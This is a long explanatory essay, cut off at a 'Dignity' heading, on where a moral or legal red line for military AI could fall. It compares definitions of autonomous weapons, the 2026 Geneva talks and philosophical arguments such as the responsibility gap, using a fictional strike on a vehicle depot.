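# Where to draw a moral red line for military AI: full autonomy, target prioritisation or intelligence analysis

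## How a target is chosen, and where a line could be drawn

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points between gathering information about an enemy and firing a weapon. Software sorts images and intercepted messages, flags objects that look like military equipment, suggests what to attack and in what order, and in some weapons carries out the attack with no further human input. People who want to prohibit some military uses of AI disagree about which step to prohibit. Some would forbid weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Others would forbid machines from suggesting or ranking targets, even where a person approves every strike. Still others would draw the line earlier, at the analysis that determines who is considered as a possible target.

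In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, in February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that at ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper said during the campaign that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). If he was right, a ban on weapons that attack without human approval would not have affected those strikes, but a ban on letting machines propose or rank targets might have changed them a great deal.

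### The depot

This section follows a fictional strike from beginning to end. An army wants to slow the flow of enemy vehicles to the front. The enemy repairs trucks in a walled yard with three long sheds on the edge of a town, and houses begin about 60 metres from the wall. Militaries divide the work of targeting in different ways, but seven steps are enough to distinguish the disputes about AI's role: collection, analysis, nomination, prioritisation, weapon assignment, approval and engagement. Together they form the targeting chain.

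In *collection*, intelligence staff decide where to point their sensors. A drone photographs the yard, a satellite passes over, and a listening post records radio traffic. This usually produces far more raw data than the staff can look at. AI helps mainly by combining the data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe systems that take in sensor reports, imagery, weather, social media posts and commercially bought data, and keep it all in one knowledge base that updates in near real time.

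*Analysis* turns the data into claims about who or what is where, before anyone has proposed an attack. For the depot, the claims might be that eleven military trucks are in the middle shed, and that about forty workers are on site by day and almost nobody after ten at night. Human analysts traditionally did this work and decided what to report. Computer-vision models can now find and track the vehicles, and language software can search the intercepted messages, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of military systems, *Stop Saying "AI"*.

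A targeting officer then reads the claims and proposes the depot as a target. This step, called *nomination*, produces a list entry with a location, a description and a reason for attacking. Software can make the proposal instead, for example by flagging every yard in the region whose traffic resembles that of known depots. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a more troubling example, in which a system marks a person as a potential target because his daily habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion. An officer still decides, at least formally, whether to accept the proposal.

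By now the list may hold two hundred entries. *Prioritisation* puts them in order, which determines what people examine and strike first. The staff rank the targets by the commander's priorities, or accept a ranking from software, and the depot might be number 14. American air planners allot about 24 hours of a 72-hour cycle to nomination and prioritisation together, and in recent operations they have done most of the work in spreadsheets and slides, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Copies of these files come to differ, so if new information moves a building to the no-strike list, a planner with an old file may still send aircraft to bomb it. A single shared system would remove that particular danger.

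*Weapon assignment* pairs the target with a munition and a means of delivering it. Planners consider how the shed is built, what damage the commander wants, and which weapons and aircraft are available. Here they choose one small guided bomb and a strike at two in the morning, after the workers have left. How much AI can do at this step is less clear. Defense One (2026) lists matching munitions to targets as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and assessing damage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to choose weapons reliably for air strikes, but they expect it to do well at the related job of assigning aircraft to missions, which resembles scheduling parcel deliveries.

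*Approval* belongs to a commander, who receives the evidence, a weapon recommendation and an estimate of civilian harm, and answers yes, no or not yet. Software can assemble this information and send it up the chain of command. Once the commander says yes, Maven can automatically send the target data and fire orders to artillery units.

*Engagement* is the attack. The aircrew receive an order, find the shed, check that it is the right one and release the bomb. AI can help them track the target or, in an autonomous weapon, find and attack it without them.

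Other writers divide the chain differently, and the division affects the argument. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of Maven from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six steps: identify, locate, filter down to lawful targets, prioritise, assign, fire. The essayist chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, reckons that AI now performs four of the six and leaves people with the filtering and the decision to fire. This account makes legality seem to depend on only one or two late steps. In the depot case, the lawfulness of the strike also depends on what the analysts claimed about the sheds and on the bomb and the hour that the planners picked.

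Blanchard and Bruun condense several militaries' doctrine into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Nomination, prioritisation and weapon assignment belong to the second phase and engagement to the third, with approval between them. Collection and analysis inform every phase and continue during the mission. Goal-setting and assessment lie outside the seven steps, although a photograph of the wrecked shed becomes new data for collection. The phases often overlap or lead back to earlier ones. Blanchard and Bruun stress that although force is used in the third phase, the decision to use it can begin in the first.

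American doctrine divides the process more finely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) puts the commander's decision and its execution in separate phases, and has separate steps for "dynamic" targets, which are identified too late for the planned cycle. If the eleven trucks left the yard and a drone spotted them on the road, a person or a machine would still have to do the work of all seven steps, in much less time.

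### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated, though official definitions differ in ways that matter. It compares sensor data with a target profile, the set of measurable features that the system treats as signs of a target. *Frequently asked questions* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the examples of a military vehicle's shape, speed, or infrared or radar signature. None of this requires AI. Some experts class landmines as autonomous weapons, and warships already carry defences that use fairly simple rules to detect and shoot down incoming missiles. However, a missile that uses AI to navigate is not autonomous in this sense if a person picked its target.

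A decision-support system is software that describes, predicts or recommends, and leaves the decision to use force to a person. At the depot, reporting eleven trucks in the middle shed is description, estimating that they will leave within two days is prediction, and proposing the depot as a target, or the bomb and the hour, is recommendation. One system may do all three or only one. People tend to worry most about recommendations, since a recommendation already includes a judgement about what to do, but a wrong description can be just as deadly if everyone who later uses it believes it.

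Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how they lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for an army truck attacks the bus unless something stops it, while a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. They also say that autonomous weapons work only during mission execution, whereas decision support can be used at almost any stage, though in their view its use for setting a campaign's overall goals is still mostly an aspiration.

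The distinction is real, but the same machine can fall on either side of it. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Even without a change of setting, a decision-support system can become what Blanchard and Bruun call a de facto autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever appears on the screen. A prohibition therefore has to name uses rather than products. Wood and colleagues add that it is rarely possible to tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, since context and limits of use usually matter more.

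### The legal rules

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all attacks, including those that involve AI. Three of its rules govern the choice of targets.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under this rule, whether the depot may be attacked depends on whether its sheds belong to the army or to a bus company. The rule applies during analysis, nomination and approval, and again at engagement, because the depot may have changed hands since anyone last checked.

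*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. It matters mainly during weapon assignment and approval, when planners and the commander weigh the advantage of attacking the trucks against the likely harm to people in the nearby houses. There is no formula for this comparison. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, warns that relying heavily on computational models may displace the contextual, qualitative judgement that the rule requires.

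The rule of *precautions* requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm. They must choose weapons and timing to limit that harm, and call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian. The rule applies at every stage, from sending the drone back for a second look to holding the bomb when lights come on in the yard.

The kind of system affects when people make these judgements. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon makes them before activation, and they may no longer hold when the weapon finds a target. With decision support, a person makes them later, at approval, but relies on information that software has helped to put together. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, and Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision support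 has had too little of that attention. Using reports about Israeli operations since October 2023, they find that such systems are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and conclude that this may limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Because they rely on reports of use and did not inspect the systems, their evidence supports the concern about the software's role better than it supports any claim about how a given system works.

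### Red lines, restrictions, and whom they bind

A red line is a prohibition that holds whatever the expected military benefit, unlike a restriction, which can be weighed against that benefit or waived. The law of war already contains both kinds of rule. It prohibits attacks aimed at civilians however large the advantage, while its proportionality rule requires attackers to weigh the incidental civilian harm they expect against the military advantage.

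The ICRC recommends both prohibitions and limits for autonomous weapons. It asks states to prohibit those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. For the rest, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Under these rules, an army might lawfully send a predictable autonomous drone to hunt trucks for an hour on an empty road beyond the depot, but never to hunt the drivers.

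Lines also differ in whom they bind. Drawing a moral line means claiming that an act is wrong, whoever does it and whatever treaties they have signed. Legal lines bind states through treaty or custom, and lawmakers may have good reasons to prohibit more or less than what is morally wrong, such as the need for a rule that soldiers can apply under fire. In advice to the United Nations on military AI generally, the ICRC starts from existing law and asks where states need further legal, policy or operational measures.

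A line drawn in a contract binds only its parties. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, named two uses it would not accept from the US military: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither condition covered identifying and prioritising targets, which chorrocks says Claude was doing inside Maven. The next day President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic's conditions could not stop the government from buying the same service elsewhere.

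### Where the candidate lines fall

| Step | What comes out for the depot | Phase in Blanchard and Bruun | Candidate line that touches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Images, radio traffic | Feeds all phases | None |
| Analysis | "Eleven trucks, middle shed" | Feeds all phases | Intelligence analysis |
| Nomination | An entry on the target list | Identifying targets | Machine nomination; full autonomy |
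| Prioritisation | Number 14 of 200 | Identifying targets | Machine prioritisation; full autonomy |
| Weapon assignment | One guided bomb, 2 a.m. | Identifying targets | None |
| Approval | The commander's yes | Between identifying and executing | Full autonomy |
| Engagement | The strike | Executing the mission | Full autonomy |

Full autonomy, in which no person chooses or approves the particular target, removes people from several steps at once. Suppose the army launches a drone over the district with a profile for military trucks and lets it search. Nobody nominated the truck it hits, ranked it above another truck, or approved the attack on it. People did choose the area and the profile, which is why Blanchard and Bruun describe such weapons as executing generalised decisions that humans made in advance.

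A line at nomination or prioritisation would apply even where a commander approves every strike. The two steps are easy to treat as one, and militaries do so. A targeting guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff puts target development and prioritisation in a single phase, and CNAS's *Project Maven* (2026), an event notice from the Center for a New American Security, credits AI with helping to "identify and prioritize thousands of targets" in Iran. But a bad nomination puts the wrong target on the list, such as the bus company's garage, while a bad ranking affects only which entries get a careful look, or any look, before the aircraft take off. The difference shrinks when software scores every building in a region and staff see only the top fifty, because the ranking then also determines which buildings are nominated.

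Intelligence analysis is the earliest stage at which a line could be drawn, and by far the broadest. A prohibition there would cover the software that found the trucks, and possibly software that detected families living near the yard. Wood and colleagues discuss intelligence processing and target nomination separately, and warn that objections to one type of system will not always apply to another. For example, an argument against machines that propose people to kill does not automatically apply to machines that count vehicles.

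### Four questions for any line

The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons aimed at people partly because they reduce human beings to data points. That objection hardly applies to an attack on an empty shed. If it is the real reason for a prohibition, a ban on all autonomous attacks is too broad, and one that ignores how software selects individuals for a human to approve may be too narrow.

*Does it catch the harmful cases?* On 28 February 2026 a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to a Semafor report relayed by chorrocks and based on unnamed officials, American intelligence records still listed the building as part of a neighbouring military compound, and human reviewers at several stages missed the error. If that is accurate, a ban on full autonomy would not have prevented the strike, and a ban on AI analysis might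 not have either, because the fault lay in a record that people had failed to update.

One test of a line is whether it permits the useful applications of AI. The ICRC, though wary of military AI, accepts that careful use of decision support may help staff to learn where civilians are and to choose weapons that endanger fewer of them. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts such claims with reports from Gaza that these systems can worsen unlawful harm in some circumstances. A line that forbade both uses would lead to avoidable deaths, though nobody has yet measured how many.

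*Can anyone check compliance?* Nobody could tell from the crater at the depot whether a commander had studied the file for an hour or clicked through it, and a Patriot battery looks the same in either mode. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality before using them. That duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear that it covers decision-support software.

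## Full autonomy as the line

A ban on some or all weapons that attack without a person choosing the target probably has more support among states than any other red line for military AI. Government experts began meeting in Geneva to discuss these weapons in 2014. Governments, the ICRC and AI companies mean different things by autonomy, though this looks like the easiest red line to draw because either a person picks the target or nobody does. Under the narrowest definitions, probably no existing weapon qualifies as autonomous.

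### What the official texts cover

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that binds only the US armed forces, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group". For example, an officer who sends a missile against a particular column of enemy tanks has selected a specific target group. If she sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model that it comes across, she has not, and the missile is an autonomous weapon.

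The directive forbids neither kind. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It does require testing, a legal review, and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the text does not define. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need, so the requirement is a restriction rather than a red line.

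The wording may soon change. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is still the latest available. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put the "appropriate levels" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the standard harder to drop.

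The ICRC defines autonomous weapons almost as the Pentagon does, but it wants states to prohibit some of them outright. Britain has used a much narrower definition. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a parliamentary committee, quotes a UK text under which an autonomous system must understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. As Enemark points out, that definition seems to cover only highly sophisticated future AI. The Ministry of Defence could therefore easily promise that it neither operated lethal autonomous weapons nor planned to develop any.

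China's definition is narrow in another way. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that take its abilities beyond what people expected. Analysts usually read this as requiring a weapon to have all five. Few armies would want such a weapon, and adding an off switch would take it outside the definition. China can support a ban on these terms, probably without giving up anything it hopes to build.

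Anthropic's line of February 2026 covers more weapons but has a weaker basis. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused to supply AI models for them because today's models are not reliable enough and the necessary safeguards do not exist. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". His refusal would lapse if the models became reliable and somebody built the safeguards, whereas a moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill would still apply.

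The expert group in Geneva has worked from a definition close to the American one. A draft its chair circulated in November 2024 described a system that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. The draft would have banned such weapons if nobody could use them in line with humanitarian law, and required human judgement and control over the rest. The group adopted a report in September 2026. Magnus Løvold, who follows the talks closely and favours a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) and blames those two countries.

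### The same drone under each wording

Suppose the trucks have left the depot, and the army launches a drone to search ten kilometres of road for an hour, using a target profile for military trucks. The operator gets no video and approves nothing, but can send a recall signal. The software does not change in flight.

| Wording | Does the drone count as autonomous? | May the army use it? |
|---|---|---|
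| US directive, 2023 | Yes, because "military trucks" is a class of targets and not a specific group | Yes, after senior review |
| ICRC proposal | Yes | Yes, if its effects are predictable and its use is limited |
| Geneva chair's draft, 2024 | Yes | Yes, if lawful and under human control |
| UK definition quoted by Enemark | No, it understands no one's intent | The definition raises no obstacle |
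| China's working paper, 2022 | Not of the unacceptable kind, since the operator can recall it | Yes |
| Anthropic's statement, 2026 | Yes, on the natural reading | Not with Anthropic's models |

Anthropic would refuse to power this drone, but China would not object to it. A Pentagon lawyer could dispute Anthropic's refusal by arguing that a recall signal keeps a person somewhere in the loop.

If the same drone has a profile for armed men on foot, it becomes forbidden under the ICRC's proposal. It still needs senior review under the American directive, and it remains acceptable under China's wording for the same reason as before.

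### Prohibiting two kinds and limiting the rest

Many supporters of a treaty want some version of the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed at people, and to restrict the rest.

Whether a weapon is predictable depends partly on where an army uses it. Suppose a truck detector recognises nine in ten military trucks and mistakes one in a thousand civilian vehicles for a military one. On a busy road with 2,000 civilian vehicles and five military trucks an hour, it will flag about 4.5 military trucks and two civilian vehicles an hour, so roughly three in ten of its targets will be civilian. On a back road with the same military traffic but only 20 civilian vehicles an hour, the same software's civilian share falls below one in two hundred. A commander who knows the detector's error rate but not the traffic cannot predict what the drone will do, which is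 why limits on area and duration belong in the proposal alongside the prohibition.

The ban on targeting people rests mainly on a moral objection to machines killing people, but there is also a practical case for it. A tank is always a military object, while a soldier stops being a lawful target as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Sensors are poor at recognising when this has happened. Enemark argues that detecting something the size and shape of a rifle does not show who is carrying it or why.

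This ban does not stop autonomous weapons from killing people, because the truck-hunting drone will kill the trucks' drivers. The ICRC's line depends on what a weapon looks for, so it does not satisfy people who object to machines killing anyone. Its advantage is that a government can tell from a weapon's target profile whether the weapon is banned.

### Borderline cases

*Ship defence guns.* A warship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, so its guns can detect and fire by themselves while the crew watches. These are autonomous weapons under the American definition, but the Pentagon exempts them from senior review. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or large attacks, provided they select only materiel (equipment) as targets. It also covers weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, so an uncrewed weapon that protects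 other uncrewed vehicles may qualify. The ICRC would allow such guns with restrictions. Few people object to a machine that shoots down missiles over open sea, but aircraft also count as materiel and may carry people. In 2003 an American Patriot system in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members.

Under a purely functional definition, a mine is an autonomous weapon, because nobody chooses the person who steps on it. Its target profile has a single feature, weight. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive by name, and treaties deal with them separately. The 1997 Ottawa convention bans anti-personnel mines for its member states, which do not include the United States, Russia or China. Milder rules apply to anti-vehicle mines. This difference in treatment is close to the ICRC's distinction between people and objects,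 and it shows that states can write such a distinction into law.

Jamming cuts drones' radio links so often in Ukraine that many drones now carry software to finish an attack alone. If the operator has already picked a truck and the drone only follows it for the last few hundred metres, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American rules. A missile that finds its target after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, as long as the crew uses it so that the chosen target is probably the only one its seeker will detect. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* equates semi-autonomous weapons with a "human in the loop", but the human's part in firing such a missile ends at launch.

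If the link instead fails before anyone has chosen a target, and the drone goes on to find one, it is an autonomous weapon. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, describes AI-guided drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to do this when jamming prevents direct control. The Pentagon applies its review to any weapon with an autonomous mode, so the review covers a drone even if that mode operates only under jamming. Amodei's category of "partially autonomous" weapons in Ukraine is harder to apply here, because an enemy jammer can make a partially autonomous drone fully autonomous mid-flight. A designer could avoid the problem by making the drone return or crash if it has no target when the link fails, but an army that kept to the line this way would lose many drones and attacks.

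*Activation over a wide area.* The Israeli-made Harpy flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it and explodes. Its makers built in limits on time and area. The person who launches it chooses the area and knows that it will attack only radars. The Pentagon's definition does not count this as selecting the targets, because "any radar in this area" is a class rather than a specific target group. The distinction is still blurred, however. It is unclear, for example, whether ten trucks spread over three villages would be a specific target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* expresses doubt that the present categories distinguish finely enough between kinds of target group, and recommends tightening them in the pending update.

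Enemark has a more concrete worry about the Harpy, which is that people may come close to the radar after launch. The weapon is apparently not built to notice them or to ensure that an operator can always call it off. The risk increases with the area and duration of the search. A weapon that searches 1,000 square kilometres for six hours covers 100 times the area for six times as long as one that searches ten square kilometres for one hour, and the commander's judgement at launch has to hold for the whole search. The American directive sets no numerical limit. It requires engagements to stay within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions, so a commander with broad intentions may be allowed a broad search.

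A "99 per cent autonomous" weapon could find the trucks, propose them as targets, rank them, pick the munition and steer the drone, leaving an operator to press one button forty times an hour. Every wording in the table permits this, at least on its face. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly lets software identify targets, draw an operator's attention to them, prioritise the selected ones and time the shot, provided an operator keeps control over the decision to select. Anthropic's wording does not apply, because a person is still in the loop.

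Enemark blames the term "fully autonomous" for this problem, since handing more functions to AI can reduce human control to an unacceptable level well before it reaches zero. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system. A House Armed Services Committee bill would similarly extend the directive to mission planning, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* connects the bill to worries about machine-made target lists. Either change would close much of the gap, but it would also apply rules written for missiles to software that counts trucks, moving the line from full autonomy to somewhere earlier in the chain.

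### The Zaporizhzhia strike

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's opinion piece *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators and outside experts found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that is good at recognising objects in video. By this account the drone had no components for remote piloting. Operators had programmed it to fly to the area, and the AI on board reportedly chose which object to attack.

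The deaths and the computer are the best-supported parts of this account. The claim that software chose the petrol station is an inference from the hardware. If the drone had no piloting link, nobody was steering it in the last seconds, but somebody could have picked the station beforehand and loaded its coordinates or a picture of it. The same computer could guide the drone to a target a person had chosen or search for anything that matched a profile. Only stored mission data or the target profile could show which happened.

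If the software picked the station, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the American and ICRC definitions. A drone that attacks a petrol station while searching for a different target would also be a good candidate for the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. It would still fall outside China's definition if it could not learn in flight. If a Russian officer had loaded the station as the target, no ban on full autonomy would cover the attack. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime in either case.

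### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has long maintained in Geneva that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and American officials have generally preferred non-binding guidance on how to apply it. A serious argument for this position is that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind whoever launches a weapon, whatever technology it uses. Existing law also forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so a treaty against unpredictable weapons may largely repeat it. New definitions would also become outdated, as the British one did.

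Defenders of autonomy also argue that machines might kill fewer civilians than people do. As Enemark, a sceptic, explains their reasoning, soldiers commit atrocities out of fear and anger, which software does not feel. If software performs better, states may even have a duty to use it, and a blanket ban would lead to more civilian deaths. He replies that even if machines caused fewer wrongful deaths per attack, there could be more deaths overall if their speed made wars more frequent or quicker to escalate. Neither side has data from real wars that could decide this.

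The argument from existing law works better against the ICRC's proposal on unpredictable weapons than against its proposal on targeting people. For unpredictable weapons, a treaty could add mostly detail. Two military lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether six hours is too long for a Harpy, and the present rules set no limit. Shared limits would help, but states could agree on those without a new prohibition. On targeting people, existing law permits an army to kill enemy soldiers who are fighting, and it contains no explicit rule that a human must choose which ones. Careful application of existing law will not stop a machine from making that choice, so anyone who believes a machine must never make it needs a new rule.

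### The Geneva talks in 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

Supporters of a ban had set 2026 as their deadline, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding instrument by the end of that year. In October 2023 he and the ICRC's president had jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that the world must not cross. The UN and the ICRC appealed to states again in August 2026 to respect a "moral red line". In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by the Turkish outlet Anews. First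 Committee resolutions are recommendations, so they show how much support a proposal has but do not bind states.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days in November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to do it within a year. Løvold describes how the text then changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all of its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could fully explain, and during the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Around two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were out of the text by half past three.

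The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, which explains the delegation's vote better than it explains Russia's policy. Løvold also blames the United States, saying that it and Russia together gradually weakened the text. However, the specific objections he reports from the last night are all Russian, and the decisive session was closed, so the American share of the blame is harder to judge.

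Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for both prohibitions. Almost all questions of substance stay open until late 2028, including whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything. Adoption also requires consensus, so a single government could block the instrument at the end.

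Løvold concludes that serious supporters will have to work outside the CCW. The campaign against landmines did so in the 1990s and produced the Ottawa convention without the largest military powers. A similar treaty could contain both of the ICRC's prohibitions within a few years, but it would probably not bind the two states that Løvold blames for November.

### Pressure to relax human approval

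While diplomats argued about a ban, British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets, and other NATO countries were debating similar steps, Semafor reported in June 2026. Britain had not yet made a decision. Its published policy, as described by The Cove, an Australian Army website, requires "appropriate human oversight" within a wider commitment to "meaningful human control". Both phrases are loose enough that ministers could let a drone choose among trucks in a fixed area and still describe the arrangement as context-appropriate human involvement, without changing the policy's wording.

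One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." The fear of being at a disadvantage is a serious argument where jamming cuts drones off from their operators, because an army must then choose between a drone that picks its own target and one that does nothing. The argument is weaker for weapons aimed at people in towns, because jamming doesn't make a mistaken attack more acceptable. A red line in the strict sense, unlike a restriction, binds an army even when the enemy gains by crossing it, so the fear of disadvantage can't count against one.

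American planning has moved further towards autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes a future change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the text, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

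Both statements can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about the future. The revised doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

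## The moral arguments against machine killing, and how far up the chain they reach

Philosophers have mostly objected to weapons that attack without anyone approving the target. Six arguments recur in their work. An argument supports a red line only at full autonomy if a commander's approval before each attack would resolve the objection. Otherwise, it also counts against software that ranks targets or identifies people as possible targets.

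Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call an objection *deontological* if it would count against autonomous weapons even when they achieved an army's just aims with the fewest possible deaths on every side. The arguments from responsibility, dignity, reasons and the soldier's contract are deontological, so they are a natural basis for a red line. The other two arguments, about unreliable machines and about soldiers who can refuse orders, depend on consequences.

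### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gave the best-known version of this argument in "Killer Robots" (2007). As Skerker and colleagues set it out, it starts from the demanding premise that an army may wage war only if we can justly hold somebody responsible for the enemy deaths it causes. If a highly autonomous weapon kills a soldier, Sparrow argues, we cannot justly blame its programmer or the officer who launched it. We cannot blame the weapon either, since it is not a moral agent, and there is no other plausible candidate. He concludes that using the weapon is wrong, and compares it to exterminating vermin.

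The premise covers all enemy deaths, including lawful ones, and Purves and Jenkins first attacked it on this point. They argued that if a weapon never made a mistake, it is hard to see why it should matter that nobody would be answerable for one.

No weapon is flawless, though, so a reply that deals with mistakes is more useful. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a weapon can operate with no human in the loop and still be under control if its user deploys it as an extension of her own will. On this view, because she sets the weapon's limits in advance, she remains responsible for what happens within them. An officer who sends the drone that hunts military trucks for an hour to a quiet back road accepts a small, known risk, while one who sends it to a road busy with civilian traffic acts recklessly. In both cases, it is clear which officer to question and what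 she did.

The reply works for errors that the officer could have expected. But many current systems are opaque: nobody can follow how they get from input to output. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that users of such a system may not know what mistakes it could make, and so may be unable to set limits that guard against them. The officer is still responsible for launching something she did not understand, but that is a different fault from choosing to kill the people who died. Sparrow's gap therefore remains, but only for errors that nobody could foresee.

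Human approval removes Sparrow's original complaint, because someone has then decided that this soldier should die. Other responsibility gaps can remain. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), an article on teams of people and robot swarms, summarises four that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished in 2021. Suppose software wrongly lists a bus company's garage as an army depot, a commander approves the strike after reading a convincing file, and two mechanics die. If everyone was careful, perhaps nobody deserves blame, which is a *culpability gap*. The commander may also be unable to explain why the software picked the garage (a gap in *moral accountability*), and then the army cannot give the public an explanation either (*public accountability*). There was also a gap in *active responsibility* before the strike if nobody involved had the knowledge, ability or motivation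 to stop it.

So a weaker form of the argument applies to ranking and analysis. A mistaken human analyst could cause the same two deaths, but investigators could ask her what she saw and why she took the garage for a depot. An army that uses software could make up for some of this loss by keeping records of the software's inputs and versions, and by naming an officer who answers for its performance. The argument is a good reason to put conditions on the software, but it doesn't show that nobody may use it.

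### Dignity

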